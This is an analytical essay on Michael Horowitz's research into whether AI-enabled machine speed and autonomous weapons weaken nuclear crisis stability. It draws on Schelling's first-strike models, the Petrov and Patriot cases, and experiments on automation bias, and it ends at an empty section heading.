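# Michael Horowitz on whether AI-enabled speed undermines crisis stability

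## Horowitz's question and his 2018 account of AI and military power

Crisis stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, so fear of an attack does not itself cause war. Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has asked since 2018 whether artificial intelligence (AI) weakens that condition by making war faster. The question is whether either of two hostile states gains a reason to shoot first when both have forces that can find a target and fire on it before any person has had time to deliberate.

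Horowitz directs Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the university, and is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. From 2022 to 2024, according to Perry World House's *Michael C. Horowitz*, he was Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities, and he helped shape the Pentagon's 2023 update of its directive on autonomous weapons.

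An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Machine speed is a pace of operations set by algorithms and too fast for people to follow step by step. The two often go together, but a force can fight at machine speed without autonomous weapons. For example, software can find the targets and draft the plan while an officer approves each shot without being able to retrace how the software arrived at it.

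### When it pays to strike first

Much of the reasoning behind crisis stability comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, and that the other suspects the same of him, so either might fire in what he believes is self-defence.

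Schelling turns the story into a small game. Each side receives 1 if neither attacks, 0 if both attack at once, *h* if it attacks alone and −*h* if the other side attacks alone, where *h* is less than 1. Peace is the best outcome for both sides, and two clear-headed players who know this will hold back. Schelling then gives each player a known probability of attacking even though he should not, whether from irrationality or by mistake. If the opponent's probability is *P*, a player who attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*, while a player who holds back can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Holding back is better only if *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

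With *h* at 0.5, a 20 per cent chance of an irrational attack on each side changes neither player's decision. If one player's chance rises to 80 per cent, the other player attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks too. In this model, fear doesn't affect either player's choice until it crosses a threshold, above which both attack.

Schelling had bombers and missiles in mind, but his inequality can also be used to identify where speed could do harm. Faster forces would raise *h* if a quick strike left the victim less able to retaliate, and they would raise *P* if fast systems made errors that nobody caught in time. Speed could also improve stability, since a quicker defence lowers the reward for attacking. The model does not show which effect is larger.

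In the nuclear case *h* depends mostly on whether a first strike can disarm the victim. By Schelling's test, a balance is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Two gunfighters in the Old West could each kill the other, but only the one who drew first was likely to live, so both had reason to draw. If each had been sure of living long enough to fire back with steady aim, neither would have gained by hurrying. Strategists call the nuclear equivalent a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay of the late 1950s that influenced Schelling, argued that counting weapons is a poor guide to deterrence, which depends on how many would survive. Schelling gave the example that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as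 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival.

Schelling also observed that a state confident that its forces could survive an attack and retaliate has less need to react quickly to what may be a false alarm. Horowitz later built on this idea when he argued that the danger of AI depends mainly on how secure a state believes its second-strike capability is.

That later argument concerns strategic stability, the wider condition in which rivals see no need to start or escalate a war they have not deliberately chosen. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats the absence of pressure to strike first as its core. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling in the *Texas National Security Review*, strategists never agreed on one definition, although most had in mind a world in which each side could inflict terrible damage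 even after being hit. The essay also describes Schelling's advice to President Kennedy, during the 1961 Berlin crisis, to plan for nuclear use as a contest of nerve and bargaining. States sometimes want a crisis to feel dangerous so that it frightens a rival, and they may then not regard every loss of stability as harmful.

### An engine rather than a weapon

Horowitz first set out his view of military AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He asked how AI would change the relative strength of states, a broader question than how it would affect crises. He began by arguing that AI is an enabling technology rather than a weapon, and so is closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a submarine.

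He distinguished three kinds of use for AI. It can direct a vehicle or a group of drones without a human at the controls. It can interpret information, as in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to automate the analysis of drone video, where the underlying task is much like tagging holiday photographs. Several systems together can also help run a battle by sifting large amounts of data and recommending moves to a commander or passing them directly to other machines.

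If AI is an enabler, there is no AI arsenal to count. Horowitz noted that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to measure than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so he expected states to assume the worst about each other. This seems to be one of the article's more important points for crisis stability, because two states with fast software of unknown quality would have to guess each other's probabilities of attack, which Schelling's players could see.

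### Adoption capacity theory

Horowitz relies mainly on adoption capacity theory, which he had developed to explain how major military innovations spread. He distinguishes a new technology from a military innovation, which he defines as a significant change in how a force organises itself and fights. In his theory, two kinds of cost determine who adopts an innovation and how fast it spreads.

The financial requirement is the price of each unit of hardware, which tends to fall when the underlying technology has a commercial market. The organisational requirement is how much a military must change to adopt the innovation. It is greater if the military must rethink what it sees as its central task, or if its leaders, such as fighter pilots in an air force, stand to lose status. Only rich countries can adopt an expensive innovation, but the strongest military can fail to adopt one that is cheap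 but disruptive, to the benefit of a younger or more flexible rival.

His example is the aircraft carrier, which Britain's Royal Navy invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was also the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to treat the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own. The Soviet Union understood the idea but tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, because launching and recovering aircraft while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is very hard.

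Horowitz saw the same pattern beginning in American AI. Project Maven was easy to accept because it helped analysts with work they already did and threatened nobody's career. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off and land on a carrier by itself, might have competed with piloted aircraft, and the Navy chose instead to buy a refuelling drone that would support them. He feared that the United States could, like the Royal Navy, invent the technology and then lose to a country that used it better.

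Horowitz acknowledged in 2018 that he had built his theory for mature innovations and that, in his judgement, no military had yet used AI in a way that qualified as one. AI in war had not even reached the stage of the first tanks in the First World War. Because the article applies the theory before the evidence is available, it is best read as a set of conditional forecasts.

### Fast spread, slow spread and speed

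The most important condition was where useful military AI would come from. If it came mostly from commercial research, Horowitz expected it to spread quickly. Companies would copy one another, and some would publish their tools, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less, and it can spread as easily as any other software. The advantage of moving first would then be brief. Competition would be more like the late nineteenth-century rivalry in steel and chemicals, which involved many countries, than the two-sided race to the moon. Militaries with software of similar quality might seek an advantage in numbers, sending large swarms of cheap drones against small fleets of expensive aircraft.

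If the decisive systems came from military research alone, they would spread slowly and early adopters would keep their lead. Horowitz's best candidate for such a system was software that coordinates an entire battle at machine speed, which has no close civilian counterpart. Military systems must also withstand more jamming and deception than most commercial products. A few great powers would then widen their lead over other countries, and power could shift sharply among them. A Chinese military more willing than the American one to rely on such software might gain the advantage in the Pacific.

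Horowitz expected a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, whether AI spread slowly or quickly. States would hurry to deploy it in both cases, fearing a gap they could not close if it spread slowly and trying just to keep up if it spread quickly.

The article has only a few sentences on speed, but one of them matters a good deal for what came later. Horowitz wrote that fighting at machine speed can dramatically raise the pace of operations even if humans still make the final decisions about lethal force. Leaving those decisions to humans therefore does not keep a war slow, because they approve or refuse at the end of a process that algorithms have already accelerated, and the opponent has to respond to the pace of the whole process.

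Horowitz did not connect his account of diffusion to his remark about speed, but the connection is a fairly direct inference. If commercial AI spreads fast, a state's advantage in speed will not last, because its rival will soon have it too. Both sides will then be exposed to fast attack. Before that happens, the leading state may be tempted to use its advantage while it still has one. If military AI spreads slowly, the leader has less reason to hurry, but the state that is behind may fear an attack it cannot match.

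Two militaries that are exposed to each other's attacks may still avoid a first strike, as Horowitz's example of the machine gun suggests. The gun helped the attacker when only one army had it, but once both had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the trenches. The 2018 article leaves open whether speed that both sides share would help the attacker or the defender more, and so whether it would lead to a first strike or a stalemate. It lists early warning, rapid targeting and crisis stability as subjects for future research, and Horowitz took them up the following year in "When speed kills".

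More recent evidence does not fully match either of his two scenarios. The technology is spreading quickly. Open models, which developers release for others to run, make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics networks and robots, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Military use is spreading less evenly. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks. AI has a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, according to GovAI's summary of the paper, while physical autonomous systems look harder to field widely. Horowitz drew roughly the same contrast between Project Maven and the X-47B. This contrast also suggests that machine speed may reach many forces through their planning and intelligence staffs, with people still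 formally in charge of the weapons.

### What changed after 2018

The article's technical forecasts are now dated. Horowitz limited his analysis to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task such as playing the board game Go, which he thought most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades. He cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. Large language models, which handle many kinds of work with one system, arrived far sooner than such figures implied. This probably strengthens the case that AI will spread rapidly among militaries, since they can adapt a general model instead of building a separate algorithm for every job.

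Horowitz still emphasises adoption over invention. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argued against organising American policy around a rush to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed human cognition. It used the same comparisons as the 2018 article. Nikolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, yet the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage lay in production. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that China was concentrating on putting existing AI to work across its industries, and that the United States could make the most advanced models in the world and still fall behind countries that used theirs better, which would repeat the Royal Navy's mistake across a whole government and economy.

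Some of Horowitz and Kahn's evidence is weaker than their argument. They cited industry surveys in which 88 per cent of pilot projects never reached production, which is weak evidence about armed forces. Their list of the models' failings, including shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory, described the systems of 2025 and quickly became dated. The case for adoption can hold even if models are better than they expected. It would be much weaker if the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system could stop others from catching up. Horowitz had considered this possibility in 2018 and thought such a large lead unlikely. In 2025 he and Kahn addressed it again, answering that no single actor had captured electricity.

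His attitude to the language of racing did change. In 2018 he thought the comparison with the space race was imprecise but could be useful if it got the bureaucracy and the public to pay attention. By 2025 officials were talking about a Manhattan Project for AGI, and he and Kahn wrote that "racing toward a myth is not sound policy". They preferred to call the competition with China a marathon. They did not ask officials to stop thinking about AGI, and in the same month Horowitz was a series editor of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

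The essay is mostly about economic policy, but the disagreement over AGI also matters for crises. A government that believes its rival is about to gain permanent superiority has a motive to act before that happens, even if the rival has no plan to attack. That motive is much weaker if Horowitz and Kahn are right that the gains from AI will come gradually and that others will share them.

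## The case that faster war makes crises less stable

Horowitz addressed crisis stability in "When speed kills", a 2019 article on autonomous weapons in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. He gave a talk with nearly the same title at Oxford that year. According to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he examined arms races, deterrence and escalation in light of these weapons' potential to speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield choices.

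Speed and loss of control do not always occur together. A missile-defence battery on its automatic setting reacts faster than any crew, but it fires only at missiles approaching the ship or base it protects. An uncrewed submarine on a long patrol may move slowly and still be out of contact with its owner for weeks. Speed is dangerous mainly because it leaves leaders too little time to think, whereas loss of control may leave them unable to stop what they have started.

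Horowitz described both as possible rather than established, and the evidence is still thin. In 2026 he judged it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how algorithms would affect nuclear strategic stability. The case therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how faster war could make crises less stable.

### Fear of losing quickly

Militaries want machine speed so that they can act before an opponent can respond, and they fear an opponent having it for the same reason. Horowitz told a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. Sullivan writes in *Risky Business* that Horowitz also said fear of a quick defeat could lead nuclear-armed states to automate their first-strike forces.

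Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, explained how this fear might build. Faster reactions give a machine an edge in single engagements, such as dogfighting or evading an air-defence missile, and many small advantages add up to a faster campaign. The slower side may then fall so far behind that it cannot tell when defeat is close. Leaders who expect this have a reason to escalate while they still can, in the worst case by using nuclear weapons first.

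A calculation similar to Schelling's game, but simpler, shows how fear of a fast defeat can change a decision. The numbers are invented for this illustration. Let *W* be the value a state places on peace, *F* the value it places on a war in which it strikes first, and *S* the value it places on a war in which the enemy does. Let *p* be the chance it assigns to being attacked if it waits. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*W* + *pS*, and attacking is worth *F*, so the state does better by attacking when *p* is greater than (*W* − *F*)/(*W* − *S*).

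Suppose that *W* is 0, *F* is −40 and *S* is −50. Both wars would be disastrous, but striking first is slightly better than being struck first, so the state attacks only if it thinks an attack on itself is more than 80 per cent likely. Now suppose that faster weapons make a surprise attack far more damaging, so that *S* falls to −100 and the other values stay the same. The threshold drops to 40 per cent, so a government that sees an even chance of being attacked now strikes first when it would previously have waited.

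In this example, waiting has become riskier, although neither government has become more aggressive and starting a war is no more attractive than it was. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear increases the other's, as in Schelling's game. But the threshold would not move if speed made war worse in the same proportion for the side that started it as for the side that was attacked.

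A nuclear state that fears a fast defeat can also change its posture long before any crisis. Horowitz, citing "When speed kills", named two changes that faster conventional war could encourage. One is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. This saves missiles that the attack might destroy, but leaders must decide within minutes, relying on sensor data. The other is pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons. They can then retaliate if the leader is killed, but more people are able to start a nuclear war. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated such authority in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

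Horowitz and colleagues reported that American officials worried first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more that their warning systems would miss a real attack. China was investing in AI partly to reduce that risk. A system tuned to miss nothing will tend to raise more false alarms, and in a crisis each alarm makes a government more likely to believe it is under attack.

Fast software can also help by recognising a launch sooner, which gives the leader more of the missile's flight time in which to think. Horowitz and his co-authors accepted this but noted that a faster reaction might be useful to one state and harmful when both have it. The system that gives each side more time is also one that the other side has to fear.

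### Giving up control

When people have less control over weapons, escalation can happen without anyone choosing it. Accidental escalation is an act that nobody intended, caused by a malfunction, an error or a loss of control, such as an autonomous weapon hitting the wrong target. Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that crosses an adversary's red line without the actor knowing it, such as a strike on an army's communications by an attacker who does not know that the same network also carries nuclear orders.

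Software failures can be hard to foresee. In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when crossing the international date line triggered a software fault. Horowitz and colleagues used the case to show the risk in complex systems that act faster than people can intervene. They also considered a scenario in which a third country hacks one side's autonomous weapons during a limited war and turns them on new targets. The victim would have very little time to work out who was responsible.

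A state may still give up control on purpose, because this can make a threat more believable. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In Schelling's example, one driver wins by throwing his steering wheel out of the car where the other can see it. Nuclear threats can also be hard to believe, because a leader who carried one out against a nuclear-armed rival would invite devastating retaliation. A computer could be programmed to launch anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz credit "When speed kills" with the idea that automation could let leaders tie their hands more literally than a public promise does.

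Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that automation resides in software and is difficult to demonstrate before a crisis, a point they credited to Horowitz's then forthcoming journal article. A state that automates could therefore lose the ability to back down without gaining any influence over its rival. If both sides automate, neither can back down when their threats collide.

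The closest historical case is Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and it would then use light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, between about 15 minutes and an hour, it passed launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch codes to missile silos as they flew over the country. A person still made the final decision. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was, and some former officials said the Soviet Union never deployed it.

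The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, so it does not fit the story of the steering wheel. Former officers said that its purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, who would be under less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. In the terms of the calculation above, it made waiting less risky. This is a problem for any general claim that less human control means less stability. But the secrecy had a drawback, because the Americans could not take the system into account.

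Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo formerly called Status-6, shows how losing control of a weapon can be dangerous even without great speed. At its reported 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Russia could not recall it, Russia and the United States would have to negotiate an end to the war with a nuclear strike already on its way.

### Software that rivals cannot see

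Horowitz argued in 2018 that states would assume the worst about each other's AI because they could not measure it. This problem is acute for autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, observed that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical from outside. The difference could be a box that an operator ticks on a screen, which the owner could change minutes after an inspector confirmed that it was unticked.

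A state in this position may enter an arms race in response to what its rival might have done. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for tasks that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that the United States might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to trust machines. If both governments reason this way, each can end up with weapons it would have preferred neither side to have.

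Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, drew a stronger conclusion than Horowitz. They argued that autonomous weapons are bound to spread and cause an arms race, which would make crises less stable and escalation more likely. For this reason, they were critical of the weapons and supported a ban.

Their central scenario is a severe crisis in which two states have deployed swarms of small armed drones close to each other. Neither side can wait for a person to assess a sudden movement, because its swarm might be destroyed first, so the software must evade or counter-attack within a fraction of a second. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or a simple malfunction, could start an exchange that neither government wanted. No one could test the encounter in advance, since neither side has access to the other's algorithms.

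Altmann and Sauer cite examples from commerce as evidence that interacting algorithms can escalate out of control. In April 2011 the pricing software of two booksellers on Amazon drove the asking price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading helped drive American share prices down sharply until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Two hostile states have no comparable authority above them that can halt both at once. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" for the feared military equivalent.

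The comparison shows that such interactions are possible, not that they are likely. Traders and booksellers had accepted the risk of a bad price, while an armed force has much stronger reasons to limit what its software may do. Altmann and Sauer acknowledged that the danger of very fast friendly fire already gives militaries a reason to keep people involved, but they expected competition for speed to outweigh that reason.

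Altmann and Sauer also argued that swarms would make a planned attack more attractive. Drones keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, cost little, and can overwhelm a defence from many directions. Even if no state could be sure of disarming a nuclear rival this way, the possibility would make both sides more nervous. But they expected the escalatory spiral only between rivals that both have autonomous weapons.

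Horowitz accepts most of these mechanisms but not that they must make crises less stable overall. In 2019 he and his co-authors concluded that the net effect of automation on nuclear stability was still unknown, though the potential risks were large. They thought AI might even spread widely enough to narrow the gap between strong and weak armies, and so reduce weaker states' reliance on nuclear weapons. Horowitz has since objected that many pessimistic arguments assume states will act against their own interests. Commanders want systems that work, and leaders usually want to keep control over escalation. He still regards machine-speed conflict as a risk, particularly for states without secure second-strike forces, according to a podcast summary by the Texas National Security Review (2026).

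The disagreement is therefore about which pressure is stronger when a government fears it is falling behind. Altmann and Sauer think the need for speed will be stronger. Horowitz thinks it depends on the state and how it uses AI. His conclusion seems safer on the evidence so far, but it gives much less guidance about what will happen in a particular crisis.

### What experiments and wargames have found

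The most detailed experimental evidence concerns the credibility of automated threats rather than speed. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read an ambiguous warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia. They then read an explicit threat from Putin to use at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions, Putin himself would decide whether to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

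The first study surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. After an explicit threat of either kind, the share rose from 35 to 56 per cent for those who thought Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

The second study, of about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, was a harder test because Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence telling respondents that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they gave this version to 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom read both kinds of explicit threat in random order. Automated threats produced uneven results compared with explicit threats that left the decision to Putin.

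| Study | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Reluctance to cross Russia's line | Fear of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Higher by about 12 percentage points | Higher: 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9 per cent | Higher by about 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
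| 117 MPs | No significant difference | Higher: support for crossing it was about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain, because they were less willing to cross the line when a machine would respond, yet they thought nuclear use no more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggested that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or that they expected voters to forgive them for backing down from such an unusual threat. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. The difference among MPs was only 0.18 of a point on the seven-point scale.

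The experiment also removed the most important practical problem, which is verifying that an automated system is switched on. Respondents who read about the system learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that it was. A real government would have to judge this without being able to inspect the software, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledged that doubt on this point could weaken the threat. Their results therefore show a possible temptation to automate under favourable conditions, which is in some tension with Horowitz's later argument that leaders prefer to keep their freedom to decide.

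Wargames come closer to the question of speed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues for the think tank RAND, used one as early evidence. According to RAND's published description of the findings, machine decision-making can produce inadvertent escalation or change how deterrence works. Speed was one of several causes, which also included the difference between machine and human understanding, many countries' willingness to use autonomous systems, and their lack of experience with them. The game cannot separate the effect of speed from the rest, and Wong and colleagues recommended games with further scenarios. Planners can use a wargame to find routes to escalation they had overlooked, but not to estimate how often real leaders would take them.

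In a later series of games, published in 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack an opponent's nuclear command system during a crisis. Many used it. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups given the hack launched a nuclear attack in one scenario. The results suggest that some experienced players will strike when they think they can disable the other side's response, although the games tested a cyber weakness rather than machine speed.

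### Missiles and armies still take time

One objection to the whole case is that decisions are only a small part of what sets the pace of war. An algorithm can choose a target in an instant, but the weapon still has to reach it, and troops need ships, fuel and ammunition. As Altmann and Sauer noted, ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive during the Cold War, and bombers took hours. Those delays gave people time to discover that several warnings of nuclear attack were false.

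The same limits apply to a strike against nuclear forces. To destroy a mobile missile launcher, an attacker has to find it, send its position to a weapon and wait for the weapon to arrive. Horowitz observed that the launcher may have moved by then. He also pointed out that nuclear war plans already account for conventional defeat under time pressure. Losing a conventional battle faster would therefore not necessarily weaken nuclear deterrence.

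This is a good reply to the idea that AI could finish a major war before leaders had met to discuss it. Speed can sometimes even be an advantage. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need ten minutes to assess the warning, software that assesses it in two gives the leader eight more minutes to decide, because the missile's flight time stays the same.

The objection is much weaker where weapons are already within reach of each other, as with drone swarms, air defences and cyber attacks, because deciding may then take up most of the time involved. Horowitz also noted that perceptions drive national behaviour here more than reality does, so a government that expects to lose within a day may adopt launch on warning even if its enemy would need weeks to move an army.

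Shared command systems are probably the most serious exception. Some states use the same radars and communications for conventional and nuclear forces, and Horowitz acknowledged that this complicates his reassurance about conventional defeat. A fast opening attack on that network could, within minutes, threaten a state's ability to retaliate, even if the rest of the war went slowly.

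## The case that secure retaliation limits the danger

A nuclear state that fears a fast defeat has a reason to adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, but mainly if its leaders think an attack could destroy their means of retaliating. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* centers on this condition. He set out the arguments that AI will undermine strategic stability and the arguments that it won't, and concluded that both could be right at different points in a technology's life.

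Horowitz's main claim is that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. This confidence is the government's belief about its forces, which may differ from how many of them would survive an attack. The claim covers only the choice to take risks with AI, and he accepts that a secure state can still have accidents.

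In the earlier calculation, faster weapons lowered the threshold for striking first to 40 per cent because the side that struck first suffered much less. If retaliation is certain, striking first is worth −90 and being struck is worth −100, so the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

Horowitz and colleagues made an earlier version of the argument in 2019. They noted that nuclear organisations must always be able to launch when ordered and must never launch by accident, and that the political scientist Scott Sagan considers it impossible to meet both demands. A state whose submarines will survive an attack can focus more on preventing accidental launches, because it could still retaliate after missing a warning. A state that could lose its whole arsenal in half an hour has reason to accept a system that reacts faster but makes more mistakes.

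### How AI could make a crisis safer

The simplest argument that speed can stabilise a crisis is that faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time. Horowitz links this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. Leaders with a few more minutes are more likely to reason deliberately and may notice that a warning is false.

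AI in weapons can take those minutes away again. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, describes hypersonic gliders that use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors. By its estimate, they could cut a leader's decision time from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Secure forces help because a leader who has them can wait for the weapons to land before deciding anything.

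Horowitz also argues that militaries want their systems to work. An early-warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are no real ones, and doubts about testing such systems already slow their adoption in the American military. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he said that human watch officers also train on simulated attacks. He thinks it is more useful to compare an algorithm's error rate with that of whoever did the job before.

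Horowitz's third argument comes from *Untied Hands* (2025) by Dan Reiter, a political scientist who was his undergraduate adviser. As Horowitz presents it, Reiter holds that leaders have more control over escalation than many theories assume, because they insist on the final say and preserve ways out of a conflict. A leader who handed launch decisions to a machine would lose those ways out.

This argument is convincing about the launch decision itself, but less so about launch on warning and pre-delegation. Horowitz acknowledged that a state could adopt these policies while still believing that humans were in control, but a president with four minutes to act on a computer's warning has largely formal control.

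### Petrov and the Patriot crews

In 1983 Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, registered five American missile launches that had not happened. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike" in front of the officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. The system rated the alert at its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about 50-50, but he had what he later called "a funny feeling in my gut" and reported a malfunction to his superiors.

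Petrov judged whether the machine was working, which the machine could not do. Horowitz and colleagues also drew a lesson about design. The satellites had detected a flash, but the screen showed it as a missile strike. If the screen had shown only a flash, Petrov would have been left to interpret it himself, although that would have taken him longer.

The *Introduction* to the journal roundtable that included Horowitz's article recounts another false alarm, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region, and an airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for the start of a war. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Neither this case nor Petrov's shows how often another officer would have caught the error.

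Human judgement can fail even when people formally keep control. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". This is automation bias, which means trusting a machine more than its known accuracy warrants.

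The Patriot incidents also weaken the argument that militaries will avoid flawed systems because they want their weapons to work. The US Army wanted the Patriot to work but still sent it to war with crews who trusted it too much. Patriot crews now train on similar scenarios, but the operators of a nuclear warning system might not get to learn from a first mistake.

### Learning how much to trust a machine

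Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. During the automation bias period, enthusiasm exceeds the technology's performance and users stop looking for errors. Disappointment then produces a trust gap, in which people rely on the technology less than its improved performance warrants. With more knowledge and experience, they reach calibration, where their trust roughly matches what the technology can do.

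Horowitz thinks the automation bias period is the most dangerous for strategic stability, because militaries may leave too much of early warning to algorithms or take risks in a crisis because they overrate their surveillance. A trust gap can also do harm if officers ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. His historical example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, when Union generals still preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles after better designs had matured. But he suggests that a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias.

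Some of the evidence comes from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

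Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also switched more often when the adviser had been tested extensively, and less often when they had done well in practice.

The curve fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But it includes every switch, even those from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures reliance on AI better than it measures automation bias. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background.

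In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin separated good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer by eye, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, and after adjustment for differences such as practice scores, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

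This gives some support to Horowitz's view that education can reduce automation bias, but the study could not show that training caused the difference. The researchers surveyed the cadets in 2025, three years after the public, and by then people had become more used to AI tools.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Some people may have been confident in their first answer, but the result does not fit well with a sequence of stages, because the same person could trust the AI too much on one aircraft and too little on the next. Kahn and colleagues concluded that reducing one error does not automatically reduce the other. Their deadly example of too little trust is the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejecting the ship's correct identification of it as civilian.

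Well-calibrated trust may be hardest to achieve in nuclear warning, where it matters most. People learn how far to trust a system by seeing when it is right and wrong, but nobody can watch a warning system respond to a real nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues warned that years of good performance in peacetime could give leaders a false sense of security about how the system would perform in a crisis. Better software may make this worse, since a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

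### One engagement or a whole campaign

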